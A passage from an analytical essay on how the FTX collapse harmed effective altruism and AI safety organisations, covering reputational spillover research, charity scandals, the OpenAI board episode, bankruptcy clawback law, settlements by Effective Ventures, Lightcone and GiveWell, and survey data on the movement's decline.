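Paruchuri and Misangyi expected the harm to other firms to shrink when somebody visibly took the blame, but their evidence is mixed. Whether the culprit had sacked people over the irregularities made no detectable difference. Other firms suffered no significant loss where the government was already investigating, but such cases made up only about 6% of the data. Firms with more independent directors on their boards lost more than others, although Paruchuri and Misangyi had predicted that this sign of good governance would reassure investors.

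Customers can react far more strongly than investors. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on cars from the other German makers by an average of $2,057, and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%. The study combines a model of what buyers are willing to pay with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a group that the event should not have affected. The drop in sales is measured against an estimate of what the other German makers would have sold without the scandal, so it depends on how well the comparison group stands in for them.

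German carmakers had long traded on the reputation of German engineering. That shared reputation helped all of them until Volkswagen's emissions scandal in 2015, when it became a reason to doubt them all. The buyers' suspicion had some basis. In 2020 Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over emissions from its diesel cars and vans, without admitting liability. Outsiders who blame a whole group are often unfair to most of its members, but they can't know at the time which members deserve the blame.

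These estimates greatly change the calculated value of a risky bet. In the example of the founder whose bet was worth $91 million, a scandal destroyed 20% of the other members' $5 billion of work. The table replaces that 20% with percentages from the company studies.

| Source of the percentage | Share that others lose | Cost of one scandal | Chance of scandal at which the bet stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
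| Paruchuri and Misangyi, accounting scandals | 0.27% | $13.5m | None |
| Barnett and King, accidents in the years after Bhopal | 1.1% | $55m | None |
| Invented example | 20% | $1,000m | 9.1% |
| Bachmann and colleagues, Volkswagen | 34.6% | $1,730m | 5.3% |

The bet would be worth taking under the share-price figures even if a scandal were certain, but under the Volkswagen figure, a chance of about one in nineteen would be enough to cancel its value. None of these percentages applies directly to a movement, whose members have no share price and whose losses may last for years. Still, 20% is far more than bystanders lose in a typical corporate scandal, so spillover is a strong reason for caution only if effective altruism resembles the German carmakers more than an ordinary industry.

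### Why blame spreads in some cases and helps rivals in others

People can extend blame to a group in two ways, according to the management scholars Ivana Naumovska and Edward Zajac's *How Inductive and Deductive Generalization Shape the Guilt-by-Association Phenomenon Among Firms*. When they generalise inductively, they start from the facts of the case and suspect organisations with similar traits, such as the same industry or country. When they generalise deductively, they already have a theory about which organisations misbehave and why, and they read the new case as confirmation of it. Writing about the work in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Naumovska gives the example of Chinese companies suffering for the misconduct of American ones.

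The two routes call for different replies. An organisation can answer inductive blame by pointing to differences, for instance that it has independent auditors and FTX did not. That does little to persuade someone who believed before 2022 that people who judge actions by their results will eventually lie for a good cause. That person sees Bankman-Fried as an example of a general rule, and expects an audited charity run on the same philosophy to have its own scandal in time.

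Han, Pollock and Paruchuri (2023), in *Goofus or Gallant?*, propose that outsiders mainly ask whether the cause was isolated or systemic. Similar organisations suffer if the cause looks common to all of them, but may even benefit if the culprit looks like an exception, because they seem better by comparison. This theory still needs testing, but it fits the finding that a government investigation of one company seems not to harm its neighbours.

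Rivals may also pick up the culprit's customers. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* reports that when investors learned of an accusation of accounting fraud, rivals gained in industries with little competition, where each had a good chance of winning the accused firm's business. In competitive industries, suspicion outweighed this benefit and rivals lost. Suspicion was stronger when the accusation was more serious and when the rival was harder for outsiders to assess.

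Similarity to an accused company can both hurt and help a firm. *When an industry peer is accused of financial misconduct* (Naumovska and Lavie, 2021), a study of American software companies, argues that being in the accused firm's industry brings suspicion, but that a company selling nearly the same product can gain the customers who leave. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* describes the same research, which covered 242 companies, and reports that some very close competitors gained. Bocconi University's summary of the resulting advice suggests that close competitors should stress how similar their products are, while other firms in the industry should stress how different they are.

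When a software company loses its customers, its competitors can win them over because they still want software. Effective altruism had little of this consolation after FTX. Bankman-Fried was a donor, so his failure left the charities he had funded competing for other people's money while under suspicion for resembling him. AI safety groups without ties to the movement came closest to gaining, since they could present themselves to cautious donors as the safer choice.

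### What donors did after charity scandals

Charities are a closer comparison than software companies, though there is much less evidence about them. On 9 February 2018, *The Times* reported that staff of the British aid charity Oxfam, including its director in Haiti, had paid for sex there after the 2010 earthquake. Oxfam had investigated in 2011 and let the director resign. Less than two weeks after the report, Oxfam's chief executive, Mark Goldring, told Members of Parliament that about 7,000 regular donors had cancelled their gifts.

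These people left Oxfam, but the figure does not show whether they gave the money to another charity or kept it. National totals show no sign of a mass departure from charity as a whole. The Charities Aid Foundation's yearly survey put British giving at about £10.3 billion in 2017 and £10.1 billion in 2018, a drop small enough to be noise. Most people carried on giving much as before. Donors switching charities could account for part of that stability, but showing this would require records that follow individual donors.

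Public trust in charities changed a little more than donations did, but the Oxfam scandal explains only a small part of the fall in trust. In surveys for the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, average trust was 6.7 out of 10 in 2014, 5.7 in 2016, 5.5 just after the Oxfam news in 2018 and 6.2 in 2020. The large fall came before the Oxfam scandal, when newspapers were attacking charities' fundraising methods and the collapse of the charity Kids Company was in the news. The later recovery is hard to reconcile with the permanent distrust in Tirole's model.

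Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for British government money until it had met new standards, and the minister for international development, Penny Mordaunt, demanded assurances about safeguarding from every British charity that received aid funds. An aid charity with a spotless record had extra work because of Oxfam, even if it never lost a donor. It was easier for Mordaunt to set one rule for a few hundred charities than to work out in advance which deserved suspicion.

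Outsiders seem more likely to blame a whole group when its members share a name. United Way is a network of local American charities that have their own boards but raise money under the same name. In 1992 newspapers reported lavish spending by William Aramony, the president of the national organisation, who later went to prison for fraud. Donations to the network fell by about 4% that year, although Aramony did not run the local charities and the money they raised mostly stayed in their own areas. A weak economy was also holding down donations, so the scandal caused only part of the fall, and the size of that part is unknown. Many local branches responded by withholding their dues from the national office, which punished it and signalled to donors that the branches were separate from it.

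### Effective altruism and AI safety after FTX

FTX met most of the conditions under which blame spreads to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried was far better known than any other member, and he was the first effective altruist many newspaper readers had heard of. Outsiders struggled to tell apart the organisations that shared the label with him. His public statements about risk also matched advice the movement had given to others. A critic could reasonably ask whether the cause lay in the movement as a whole, which nobody would ask about, say, his old employer Jane Street.

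Some conditions should have limited the blame on effective altruism as a whole. Prosecutors, a jury and a judge all blamed particular people, which should make the fraud look more like an exception. Most effective altruists held no customer deposits, so they had no opportunity to do what Sam Bankman-Fried did, whatever their views on risk. The movement's large funders knew many of its organisations personally, and in Tirole's model people with good information about individuals have less need to rely on the group's reputation. Strangers, such as students hearing of the movement for the first time, should therefore be more inclined to blame the whole group than a foundation that has worked with a charity for ten years would be. Surveys of opinion about effective altruism after FTX provide a direct check on this.

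The conditions for group blame were much weaker in the AI safety field. Stealing deposits from a crypto exchange has nothing to do with testing whether an AI system is dangerous, so the fraud gave no one a reason to doubt the tests. Many people in the field also had other labels that outsiders already understood, such as university professor or Google engineer. The field was tied to Bankman-Fried mainly by his money, and the organisations most closely tied to him were those that had taken it or that described themselves as part of effective altruism. An AI safety group with both connections was nearly as exposed to blame as any other effective altruist group, while a computer science department with neither was at little risk.

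Harm to the field is also harder to detect because interest in AI rose so quickly at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. If FTX discouraged some people from working on AI safety, ChatGPT attracted many more, which could easily hide the loss. Growth in the field after 2022 is therefore poor evidence that FTX did no damage, though it does limit how large the damage could have been.

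### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A year after FTX failed, people blamed effective altruism for something that involved no crime. OpenAI had started as a charity, and a non-profit board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back in his job within five days. Two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then left the board.

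Two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and neither was known as an effective altruist. Critics still blamed the movement. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put money into OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism might have set back the benefits of AI. But criticism also came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety, who said the crisis showed how fragile governance schemes motivated by effective altruism were.

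The explanation that emerged later had little to do with the movement. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had acted within its discretion and had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of worries about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of its work. In May, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors with no interest in effective altruism might have dismissed a chief executive for the same reasons.

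This makes the episode a fair example of an honest failure. The directors made a lawful decision that went badly wrong for them, and people who had no part in it shared the blame. Blame can therefore spread without misconduct. An altruist in a powerful job should expect outsiders to connect a serious failure with the movement even if it was entirely legal.

Some of this blame may have carried over from FTX. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried only two weeks earlier, and critics already had a theory that effective altruists wreck companies for the sake of their principles. Investors in chemical companies similarly treated ordinary accidents as much worse news after Bhopal than before it. Without FTX, many commentators might have seen an ordinary quarrel between a board and a chief executive. The board's silence made the critics' theory easier to believe, because for several days there was almost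 no other explanation.

The AI safety field was probably more exposed to the OpenAI board's failure than it had been to FTX. The board was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, so its failure bore directly on whether people worried about AI could be trusted with power over a company. In their letter, employees wrote that the directors had said destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". A safety researcher with no connection to effective altruism could not dismiss the board's failure as somebody else's scandal, as she could a crypto fraud. The finding that safety was not the reason for Sam Altman's firing came almost four months after newspapers had stopped covering the story.

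The evidence of harm here is what prominent people said in the days after the dismissal, and it includes no count of donations lost or jobs refused. It shows that blame can spread after a lawful failure, but not that the blame lasts or does much damage. It also doesn't show what happens when an ordinary start-up fails, since OpenAI was preparing a share sale that would value it at about $86 billion, and its directors had come close to losing nearly all of its staff.

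## How the bankruptcy reached charities that had taken FTX money

Damage to reputation falls on anyone outsiders associate with the culprit, but a bankruptcy claim falls on whoever received the money.

### How an estate recovers past payments

When an American company files for bankruptcy, everything it still owns goes into an estate, which a trustee or new managers use to pay creditors. At FTX this job fell to John J. Ray III, who replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive. The law lets the estate undo certain earlier payments, because creditors would often get nothing if a company could give its money away just before bankruptcy. This rule goes back to an English statute of 1570.

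Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (Title 11) gives the estate two main grounds for recovering "fraudulent transfers", both covering payments made in the two years before the filing. The Future Fund was nine months old when FTX filed, so all of its grants fell within that period.

The estate can recover a payment if the company made it with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. This depends on the company's intent, which the recipient may have known nothing about. The estate can also recover a payment if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for it and was in financial trouble at the time. Financial trouble includes being insolvent, becoming insolvent because of the payment, having too little capital for the business, or running up debts the company did not expect to be able to repay. This second ground requires no bad intent, so an honest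 company whose managers have misjudged its finances can meet both conditions by making a large donation.

Section 544 also lets the estate use state laws on fraudulent transfers, which commonly go back four years instead of two. Section 547 covers debts that an insolvent company paid in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, or in the year before if the recipient was an insider such as a director. If a failing company paid one favoured supplier in full and left the others with nothing, the estate can use Section 547 to recover the money for all the creditors to share. Gifts usually escape this rule because they don't pay off a debt, though an estate might try to apply it to an instalment that FTX had signed a contract to pay.

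Under section 550, the estate can also seek to recover money that the first recipient has passed on. Later recipients have a better defence, because they can keep the money if they gave something of value for it, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. A researcher who did a year's work for a charity in return for a grant might therefore be able to keep the grant even though the estate could pursue the charity.

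### Why good faith was not enough

Honest first recipients have a defence too, but they can keep only as much as they gave the bankrupt company in return. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* gives the example of a buyer who pays $300,000 for a house worth $1 million, after which the seller goes bankrupt. The estate can undo the sale, but a buyer who acted in good faith has a claim on the house for the $300,000 he paid. A charity that received a $300,000 grant gave FTX nothing in return, so by the same reasoning it cannot keep any of the grant by showing good faith.

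The U.S. Code defines value as property, or as paying off or securing a debt. A year of AI safety research might have been exactly what FTX wanted from a charity, but FTX gave the research away to the world, so it left nothing for FTX's creditors. A programmer who had charged FTX a fair price for software would have been in a much stronger position than a charity that had received the same sum.

The US *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* protects some charitable gifts from being recovered in bankruptcy. It covers gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, and larger ones if they match the donor's usual giving. However, the Act defines a charitable contribution as one made by "a natural person", meaning a human being, which on a plain reading excludes grants from FTX's companies and its foundation. The protection also applies only to the second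 ground, under which the company received too little in return. If a donor gave money away with intent to defraud creditors, the estate can recover it whoever the donor was.

These rules matter for the portfolio argument because they can apply even when a company fails honestly. Suppose a founder's company gives $5 million to charities when it is insolvent but nobody realises it, then goes bankrupt a year later. The charities may have to repay the money. If the founder had donated from his own salary, the company's estate would normally have no claim on the gifts, and the 1998 Act would offer some protection if he went bankrupt himself. A movement that encourages people to earn to give through risky companies should therefore care whether the founder or the company makes the donation.

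Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research first appears. After the FTX estate sued Lightcone, Habryka argued that Congress should have extended the 1998 protection to companies and foundations. Another forum user pointed out that this would not have saved Lightcone if the estate could prove intent to defraud. Extending the protection would also tempt the owners of a failing company to give everything to charity before creditors could claim it. The victims of a fraud get nothing from a grant, while the charity has at least done some of its work.

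For a case like FTX, the second argument is more convincing. Bankman-Fried was giving away huge sums in the same months that Alameda was using customers' deposits, and a broad exemption would have let him put those deposits beyond anyone's reach by donating them. Making a small charity repay money it spent as agreed is harder to justify. But someone has to bear that loss, and the customers had even less chance than the charity to question where the money came from.

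### The Effective Ventures settlement

Effective Ventures made the largest known repayment by a charity in the movement. In December 2023, it announced that its UK and US charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

Five months later, the UK Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reported that EV UK had returned a much smaller amount, $4,246,503.16. Habryka asked publicly how both numbers could be right and guessed that the Commission had left out the American charity. Another user confirmed that it had looked only at EV UK. The two official figures are consistent, since subtracting the UK payment from the total leaves $22.54 million, the amount the US charity had received in 2022 according to figures from the court documents.

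The US charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, which the estate let it keep. A commenter in the same discussion said this money would have been harder to recover because most of it had arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it was far from clear that Alameda was insolvent in 2018. The commenter thought EV US had probably concluded that it had no viable defence for the 2022 payments.

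EV said the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from other donors who knew about this use and supported it, and that no new donations would go towards it. That was reassuring to people thinking of giving to EV's projects, but any donor who helped pay the settlement had less to give elsewhere. EV did not name the donors, though Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the American payment.

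For the UK charity, the settlement was closer to returning an unspent gift. When it reported the collapse to the regulator on 19 November 2022, it still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, together worth about what it later returned. In the US, most of the 2022 money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, with about $750,000 each for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants.

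### What the investigations found

EV also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and project leaders, had known about the fraud.

EV published this conclusion but not the evidence behind it. It said that releasing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege, the right to withhold communications with one's lawyers from a legal opponent. The published finding covers only whether people knew of the crime, not whether anyone should have acted on earlier doubts about Bankman-Fried's ethics, such as those of the colleagues who left Alameda in 2018. EV acknowledged at the time that knowledge of criminal activity "isn't the only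 concern".

Some members of the movement asked for a further, public investigation. Zach Robinson, who became head of EV's US charity in January 2023, argues against one in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). He writes that people with sensitive information would want anonymity, and that an investigator who granted it could not publish enough detail to convince sceptics. This is a real difficulty, but it also means readers have to rely on a summary from lawyers whom EV chose and paid.

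The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022 and several times used legal powers that Mintz lacked to obtain documents from the trustees and others. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set the FTX money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for a formal defence against money-laundering charges, which a charity may need before it handles money that could be the proceeds of crime.

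The regulator was more critical of how EV UK had operated before November 2022. Two of its trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, also had roles at the FTX Foundation, and it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. EV UK had not required new trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it had given trustees and staff no formal training on such conflicts. It had financial rules but did not follow or review them regularly as its income grew.

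The Charity Commission found no evidence that these weaknesses had led to an unmanaged conflict over FTX grants, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Beckstead and MacAskill left the board during the inquiry. The inquiry ended fairly well for EV UK, whose trustees had been careless about procedure but had responded well to the crisis.

### The decision to break up EV

On the day it announced the settlements, EV said that all its projects would become independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. By November 2022 it had housed about a dozen, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which does research, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

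If one EV project accepted money from a donor who turned out to be a fraud, the whole charity could face the claim, so even projects that had received no FTX grant could share the legal risk. Robinson describes this as a central problem with EV's structure, because any lawsuit over one project's actions also harms the others. EV had no policy for what would happen if one project endangered the rest.

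The break-up had other causes besides FTX. Most of the projects wanted to leave, and running two charities with separate boards in two countries was slow and confusing. Board members oversaw so many projects that each got too little supervision. The bankruptcy made these problems expensive and urgent, but according to Robinson, the boards had already begun discussing reforms.

### AI safety organisations and other recipients

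AI safety organisations that had taken FTX money responded in different ways. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that gives university researchers practical support, returned its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. It reported the outcome on the Effective Altruism Forum because many readers there had also received FTX money and might face similar claims. The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, said soon after the collapse that it would return a $1.25 million grant. It thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whether or not the law required repayment.

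The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco, resisted the estate's requests for information. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that FTX's new managers went to court in October 2023 for documents about money the centre had received between May and September 2022. They were seeking records at that stage, not suing for repayment, but an organisation still needs lawyers to respond.

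Lightcone has given the most detailed account of a dispute with the estate. It received about $4 million in grants from FTX in 2022 through the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity it was legally part of. By November it had spent nearly all of this on offices for researchers and on LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research. Habryka says he offered the estate about $700,000, a large share of what Lightcone had left. The estate turned this down without a counter-offer and sued.

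The lawsuit also covered a deposit of about $1 million that FTX had put up for Lightcone. According to Habryka, Lightcone had never owned this money. The sale went through on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The company holding the deposit then tried to return it but could not reach anyone at FTX.

Lightcone Infrastructure eventually settled for $1.7 million. In its 2024 appeal for donations, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka writes that this was around half of what FTX had given, and that legal fees came to another 15%. Lightcone therefore had to find about 65 cents for every dollar of FTX money it had already spent on its work.

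Lightcone could not have paid the $1.7 million settlement alone, since it had run out of money by early 2023. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, and from the parent organisation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his AI safety grants. In return, Tallinn planned to withhold half of any future grants that the fund recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The settlement therefore gave FTX's creditors money that could have paid for future AI safety work.

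The estate also pursued money that had passed through other charities. GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply in poor countries, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through a group called New Venture Fund and sent it on to its top charities in May 2022. Two years later the estate proposed that GiveWell and New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000, $125,000 less than half. The agreement protected the top charities from any further claim.

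| Recipient | FTX money at issue | Amount repaid | Source of the repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures US | $22.54m | $22.54m | FTX money and other donors who agreed |
| Effective Ventures UK | $4.25m | $4.25m | FTX money and other donors who agreed |
| Lightcone | About $4m | $1.7m | Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent |
| GiveWell | $1.5m | $625,000 | GiveWell's unrestricted funds |

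Together these repayments come to about $29 million, which was a lot of money for the charities but only about a quarter of 1% of FTX's $11 billion shortfall. EV repaid all the FTX money it received in 2022, whereas Lightcone, which had almost nothing left, repaid less than half of its grants by its own rounded figures. The terms seem to have depended on an organisation's ability to pay as well as its legal position.

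Very small recipients were probably safer than they feared. In the court papers for the EV settlement, the estate's lawyers said that suing many of the smaller groups EV had passed money to would cost more than it was worth, and acknowledged that those groups might have extra defences. Senior bankruptcy lawyers on the case charged around $2,000 an hour, so a student's $5,000 travel grant would have paid for less than three hours of one lawyer's time. But these papers became public only in late 2023, so for the first year a student who had spent such a grant could not know whether the estate would ask for it back.

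### Fees, staff time and frozen money

The Mintz investigation and related legal work cost EV more than $750,000, and Robinson notes that this excludes staff time. For many months, EV's boards held hour-long meetings twice a week on top of their other work. Both charities hired their first chief executives and expanded their legal and finance teams. By the end, every board member from before the collapse had left, some because of exhaustion and others for reasons unrelated to FTX.

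FTX caused only part of this cost. In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had just started, for projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million. It would have needed more lawyers and accountants even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, though it could have hired them more slowly and cheaply. Robinson calls several of the reforms overdue.

While the lawyers worked, EV UK also could not spend the millions it had set aside. Some EV projects in the US and UK had already spent grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but never sent, so they had been using EV's general funds without permission. EV was in a financial crisis because it had lost millions in expected income and faced a possible claim against what it had already received. It responded by requiring projects to keep larger reserves and by checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000.

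Habryka put most of his energy into Lightcone's legal defence for a year. He also put off plans for a new research institute on humanity's future, because an organisation in the middle of a lawsuit was poorly placed to host one. Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million during this period, mostly because it lost FTX and other funding and only partly because of the lawsuit.

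### Why leaders said so little

Immediately after the collapse, EV required its staff and board members to get central approval for any public comment on FTX. Its lawyers had repeatedly warned that a careless statement could help the other side in court. Robinson says that opposing bankruptcy lawyers "follow no principle of charity" and are paid to get as much money as they can.

In November 2022 EV did not yet know how much FTX money it had, which of its two charities held it, or how much its projects had already spent, so a confident answer might have turned out to be false. Information privileged in the US might also lose that protection if EV shared it with its British sister charity. EV relaxed the policy slightly in late December, and from February 2023 staff needed approval only for comments on EV's relationship with FTX or its legal structure.

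MacAskill tried numerous times to publish something on the subjects people most wanted to hear about, but EV's lawyers strongly advised against it. He was on the board of EV, a charity that housed many other projects. Its legal structure exposed the projects to one another's debts, which gave them a reason to keep one another quiet. Some had no interest in discussing FTX but would still have shared the cost of any lawsuit.

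Robinson admits that the policy was too restrictive and that some leaders lost the movement's trust because of it. When EV's managers had time to question the lawyers' advice, they often found it broader than necessary. He still can't say whether adopting a strict policy was a mistake, because it may have prevented undeserved lawsuits. There is no good way to check whether it did.

Every bankruptcy lawyer Habryka consulted similarly advised him to wait before answering the estate's letters. The estate later used his silence against him, complaining in its lawsuit that he had ignored the letters. Habryka now thinks that following the advice was probably a mistake, but there is no evidence that an early reply would have produced a better settlement.

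### Firms that customers sued for their own conduct

FTX's customers have separately sued people and firms they accuse of helping Bankman-Fried. In May 2026 the law firm Fenwick & West, formerly the main outside counsel for FTX's American exchange, agreed to pay $54 million. The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026) reports the customers' claim that Fenwick "helped to craft and implement strategies that facilitated FTX's fraud". Fenwick denied wrongdoing and said it had not known about the fraud. The accounting firm Prager Metis agreed to pay $11.75 million, and Udonis Haslem, a former basketball player who had promoted FTX, agreed to pay $420,000.

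All three deals still needed a judge's approval when the parties filed them. Fenwick faced another lawsuit in Washington, in which 20 victims were seeking $525 million.

These cases rest on a different kind of claim from the one against EV. The customers accused Fenwick, which had sold FTX a service, of wrongdoing, and the amount they sought depended on the harm they said it had helped cause. The estate could claim back gifts from a charity such as EV without accusing it of anything, but only up to the amount the charity had received. Fenwick's $54 million is about twice what EV paid.

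Customers had also sued Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm handling FTX's bankruptcy, but dropped the case in October 2024 after an independent, court-appointed examiner concluded that the firm had not been complicit in the fraud. Working for FTX was therefore not enough to make a firm pay, and sharing its founder's philosophy was a much weaker connection.

Belonging to the effective altruism movement did not create a legal duty to FTX's creditors. A student who ran a local group, had never taken FTX money and had no part in the fraud owed them nothing, even if she had praised Bankman-Fried. The same was true of an AI safety researcher at a university with no FTX grant. Some people who faced no legal claims still bore part of the cost, because they worked for a project inside EV or depended on a donor who had helped another charity to settle.

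## What happened to recruiting, donations and trust after FTX

If FTX's collapse harmed effective altruism beyond the legal claims, fewer people should have joined the movement, donated through it or been willing to be associated with it.

The movement's newsletter is a typical case. From June 2020 until FTX failed, it gained an average of 289 subscribers a month and shrank in only one month, by four people. From December 2022 to September 2023, it had an average net loss of 153 a month. The change is clear, but the monthly loss was only about a quarter of 1% of a list of nearly 60,000, and most existing readers stayed.

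### Pledges, donors and readers

New pledges fell much further. For most of 2023, monthly Giving What We Can pledges were about 70% lower than in 2022. The drop was even larger in January, perhaps because there was no new-year pledge drive. The projected fall for the whole of 2023, adjusted for the seasonal pattern in giving, was 44%. The number of people actively giving through Giving What We Can dropped by only about 4%, so the group had more trouble finding new donors than keeping existing ones.

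EA Funds, which pools donations and has specialists choose the grants, lost existing donors as well as new ones. In every month from its launch in 2017 to November 2022, it had more donors than in the same month a year before. That growth ended in December 2022, and monthly donors were down about 10% from a year earlier in early 2023 and about 20% by September.

The total amount donated is a less reliable guide, because a few large gifts can change it. In the first eight months of 2023, EA Funds received 35% less than in the same months of 2022. Unusually large donations in September then cut the gap to 23%.

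80,000 Hours did far better. Its website traffic, podcast listening, newsletter sign-ups and applications for career advice all dipped in the first half of 2023, but most of its yearly totals grew strongly. It had three full-time outreach staff, more than any other organisation in the movement, and advertising may also have helped.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (projected) | Change in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
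| Effective altruism newsletter, subscribers | 54,285 | 59,538 | 58,780 | −1% |
| Introductory online course, participants | 1,026 | 1,402 | 1,155 | −18% |
| Giving What We Can, new pledges | 1,219 | 1,493 | 831 | −44% |
| EA Funds, donors | 12,438 | 11,042 | 7,800 | −29% |
| EA Global conferences, attendance | 2,583 | 4,102 | 3,231 | −21% |
| 80,000 Hours newsletter, subscribers | 172,015 | 279,409 | 487,472 | +74% |
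| 80,000 Hours job board, clicks on vacancies | 163,163 | 317,348 | 600,664 | +89% |

The projections date from August 2023 and are rough. Yearly figures can also hide a turning point. The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had 143% more active users in October 2022 than a year earlier. By August 2023, it had no more active users than a year earlier. Its average for 2023 was still projected to be 48% higher than for 2022, partly because use had climbed for most of 2022 before levelling off.

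People in the movement disagreed about what these figures meant. A member of 80,000 Hours' outreach staff thought that many of them showed a return to normal growth after an exceptional year. That is a fair explanation for the forum, which could not have kept doubling, but it fits the newsletter and EA Funds less well, because both had grown for years and then shrank. The movement should also have done well in 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings about advanced AI, a subject it had worked on for a decade. Flat figures that year were therefore a worse result than they appeared.

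### What members said about their leaders and the label

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* is the best source on opinion inside the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the movement's regular member survey and added questions about FTX in December 2022. It worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the organisations that respondents were asked to judge. In all, 1,312 people answered.

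Respondents rated their current satisfaction with the community out of ten and recalled their satisfaction at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before, 53% felt the same and 4% were more satisfied. Two thirds of those who were less satisfied gave a current rating one point lower than their earlier one.

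People may remember a larger drop in satisfaction than actually occurred. *EA Survey 2022* reports average satisfaction of 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. But it also warns that the unhappiest members may have left without filling in a survey, which would mean the real drop was larger than these figures show.

About 31% of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting people who worked at FTX or Alameda. While 58% had new concerns about its central organisations, such as the Centre and 80,000 Hours, only 25% had them about its principles. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre, though they trusted the Centre least.

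The answer most relevant to reputation was that 38% of respondents agreed that, because of the crisis, "I am less likely to associate myself with Effective Altruism publicly." Many of them probably still believed in the ideas but had decided that the name would now do them more harm than good.

A smaller survey a year later suggests that some people acted on this. Of 398 respondents in December 2023 and early January 2024, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Another 15% had stopped promoting effective altruism for a time, and 6% had stopped for good. Only about 3% had stopped donating to its projects.

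A year later, average satisfaction had not recovered. It was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among those who answered after the collapse in 2022, although respondents remembered feeling worse just after FTX failed than they did when surveyed. Over the previous year, 39% had become less involved and 29% more involved.

By then, FTX was one of many complaints. People could explain any dissatisfaction in the follow-up, and 304 did. About 13% gave FTX as a very important reason, while 22% named the movement's choice of causes and 16% named too much attention to AI, long-term risks or longtermism in general. Four per cent mentioned the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI.

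These surveys probably understate the loss, because people who had left entirely had little reason to answer. Some of the figures on behaviour are also hard to interpret, because a researcher who drops the label and stops reading the newsletter but carries on with the same work is counted as a loss to the movement in every table.

### Why polls of the public miss the people who matter most

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so FTX could not lower their opinion of it. A YouGov poll had suggested that about one in five knew the term, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* found that the share fell to about 3% after checks on whether people knew what it meant, and to about 1% on a stricter test. These results were roughly in line with a poll from May 2022, before FTX collapsed, so the collapse had not made the movement much better known.

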